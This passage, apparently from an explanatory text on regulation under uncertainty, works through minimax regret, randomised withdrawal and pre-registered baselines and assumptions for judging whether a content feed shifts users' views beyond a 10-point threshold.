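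Minimax regret, the rule from the earlier example of the editor, also uses the distance from the threshold to each end of the interval. Suppose the loss from a wrong decision equals the distance between the true shift and the threshold of 0.10. If the regulator keeps the feed and the shift is 0.37, the loss is 0.27. If it withdraws the feed and the shift is 0.03, the loss is 0.07. Withdrawing is therefore the safer choice.

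If the regulator weights a point of wrongful withdrawal and a point of wrongful permission equally, it withdraws the feed when the midpoint of the interval, here 0.20, is above the threshold. The worst-case bounds of [−0.30, 0.70] have the same midpoint, so they lead to the same decision, but the paid offer makes that decision much more robust. With the worst-case bounds, the regulator would keep the feed if it weighted each point of wrongful withdrawal more than 1.5 times as heavily as a point of wrongful permission (0.60/0.40). With the paid offer, that ratio would have to be almost four (0.27/0.07).

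The regulator could reduce the largest possible loss further by withdrawing the feed from only some users. If it withdraws the feed from a random 79% of users, the loss is at most about 0.056, whether the true shift is 0.03 or 0.37. This would also create an experiment that could narrow the interval, but it would leave the other 21% exposed to the covert technique.

A regulator that uses minimax regret must still judge which error is worse. Suppose the loss from each error is the same however far the shift is from the threshold. Then, for any interval that crosses the threshold, the regulator compares only the loss from wrongly keeping a feed with the loss from wrongly withdrawing one. If wrongly keeping one is worse, the regulator withdraws the feed, just as it would if the developer had the burden of proof.

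### Choosing a baseline or an assumption to win

Either side can gain an advantage by choosing its baseline or assumptions after seeing the data, because the verdict depends on where the interval lies. The table applies the 10-point threshold to some of the earlier results.

| Choice | Average shift | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: a rival feed | [−0.08, 0.04] | Below |
| Baseline: users' taste at sign-up | 0.25 | Above |
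| Assumptions: monotone response, and monotone selection within each reading habit | [0, 0.10] | Not above |
| Assumption: drift of at most 2 points a month | [0.13, 0.37] | Above |
| Assumption: drift of at most 3 points a month | [0.07, 0.43] | Across |

Even if the two sides agree on the baseline, each can still pick assumptions that favour it. An accuser who has to prove that the shift exceeds 10 points wins if the assumed drift limit is below 2.5 points a month and loses otherwise. The company can avoid the order by using the two monotonicity assumptions instead. Its interval of [0, 0.10] doesn't overlap with the accuser's [0.13, 0.37], so at least one of the assumptions behind them must be false. The verdict would still depend on whose analysis the regulator accepted.

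To prevent this, the regulator could fix the baseline and the assumptions before anyone sees the results. It should also fix the outcome, the date of measurement, the threshold and the rule for intervals that cross it. Otherwise a company that could no longer switch baselines might still measure at three months instead of six, when the feed has had less time to influence anyone. Deciding before launch also lets the company start a holdout at sign-up and collect data on people who have never used the feed.

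Agreeing on an assumption in advance doesn't make it true. The company also knows more than anyone else about its feed and its competitors, so it may be able to predict which baseline will favour it. An independent body should therefore make the final choice, after hearing objections from the company and its critics. If something happens that clearly breaks an assumption, such as a snap election during the study, analysts can revise the limit on drift. They should publish the original result next to the revised one, so that readers can see how much the revision changed.
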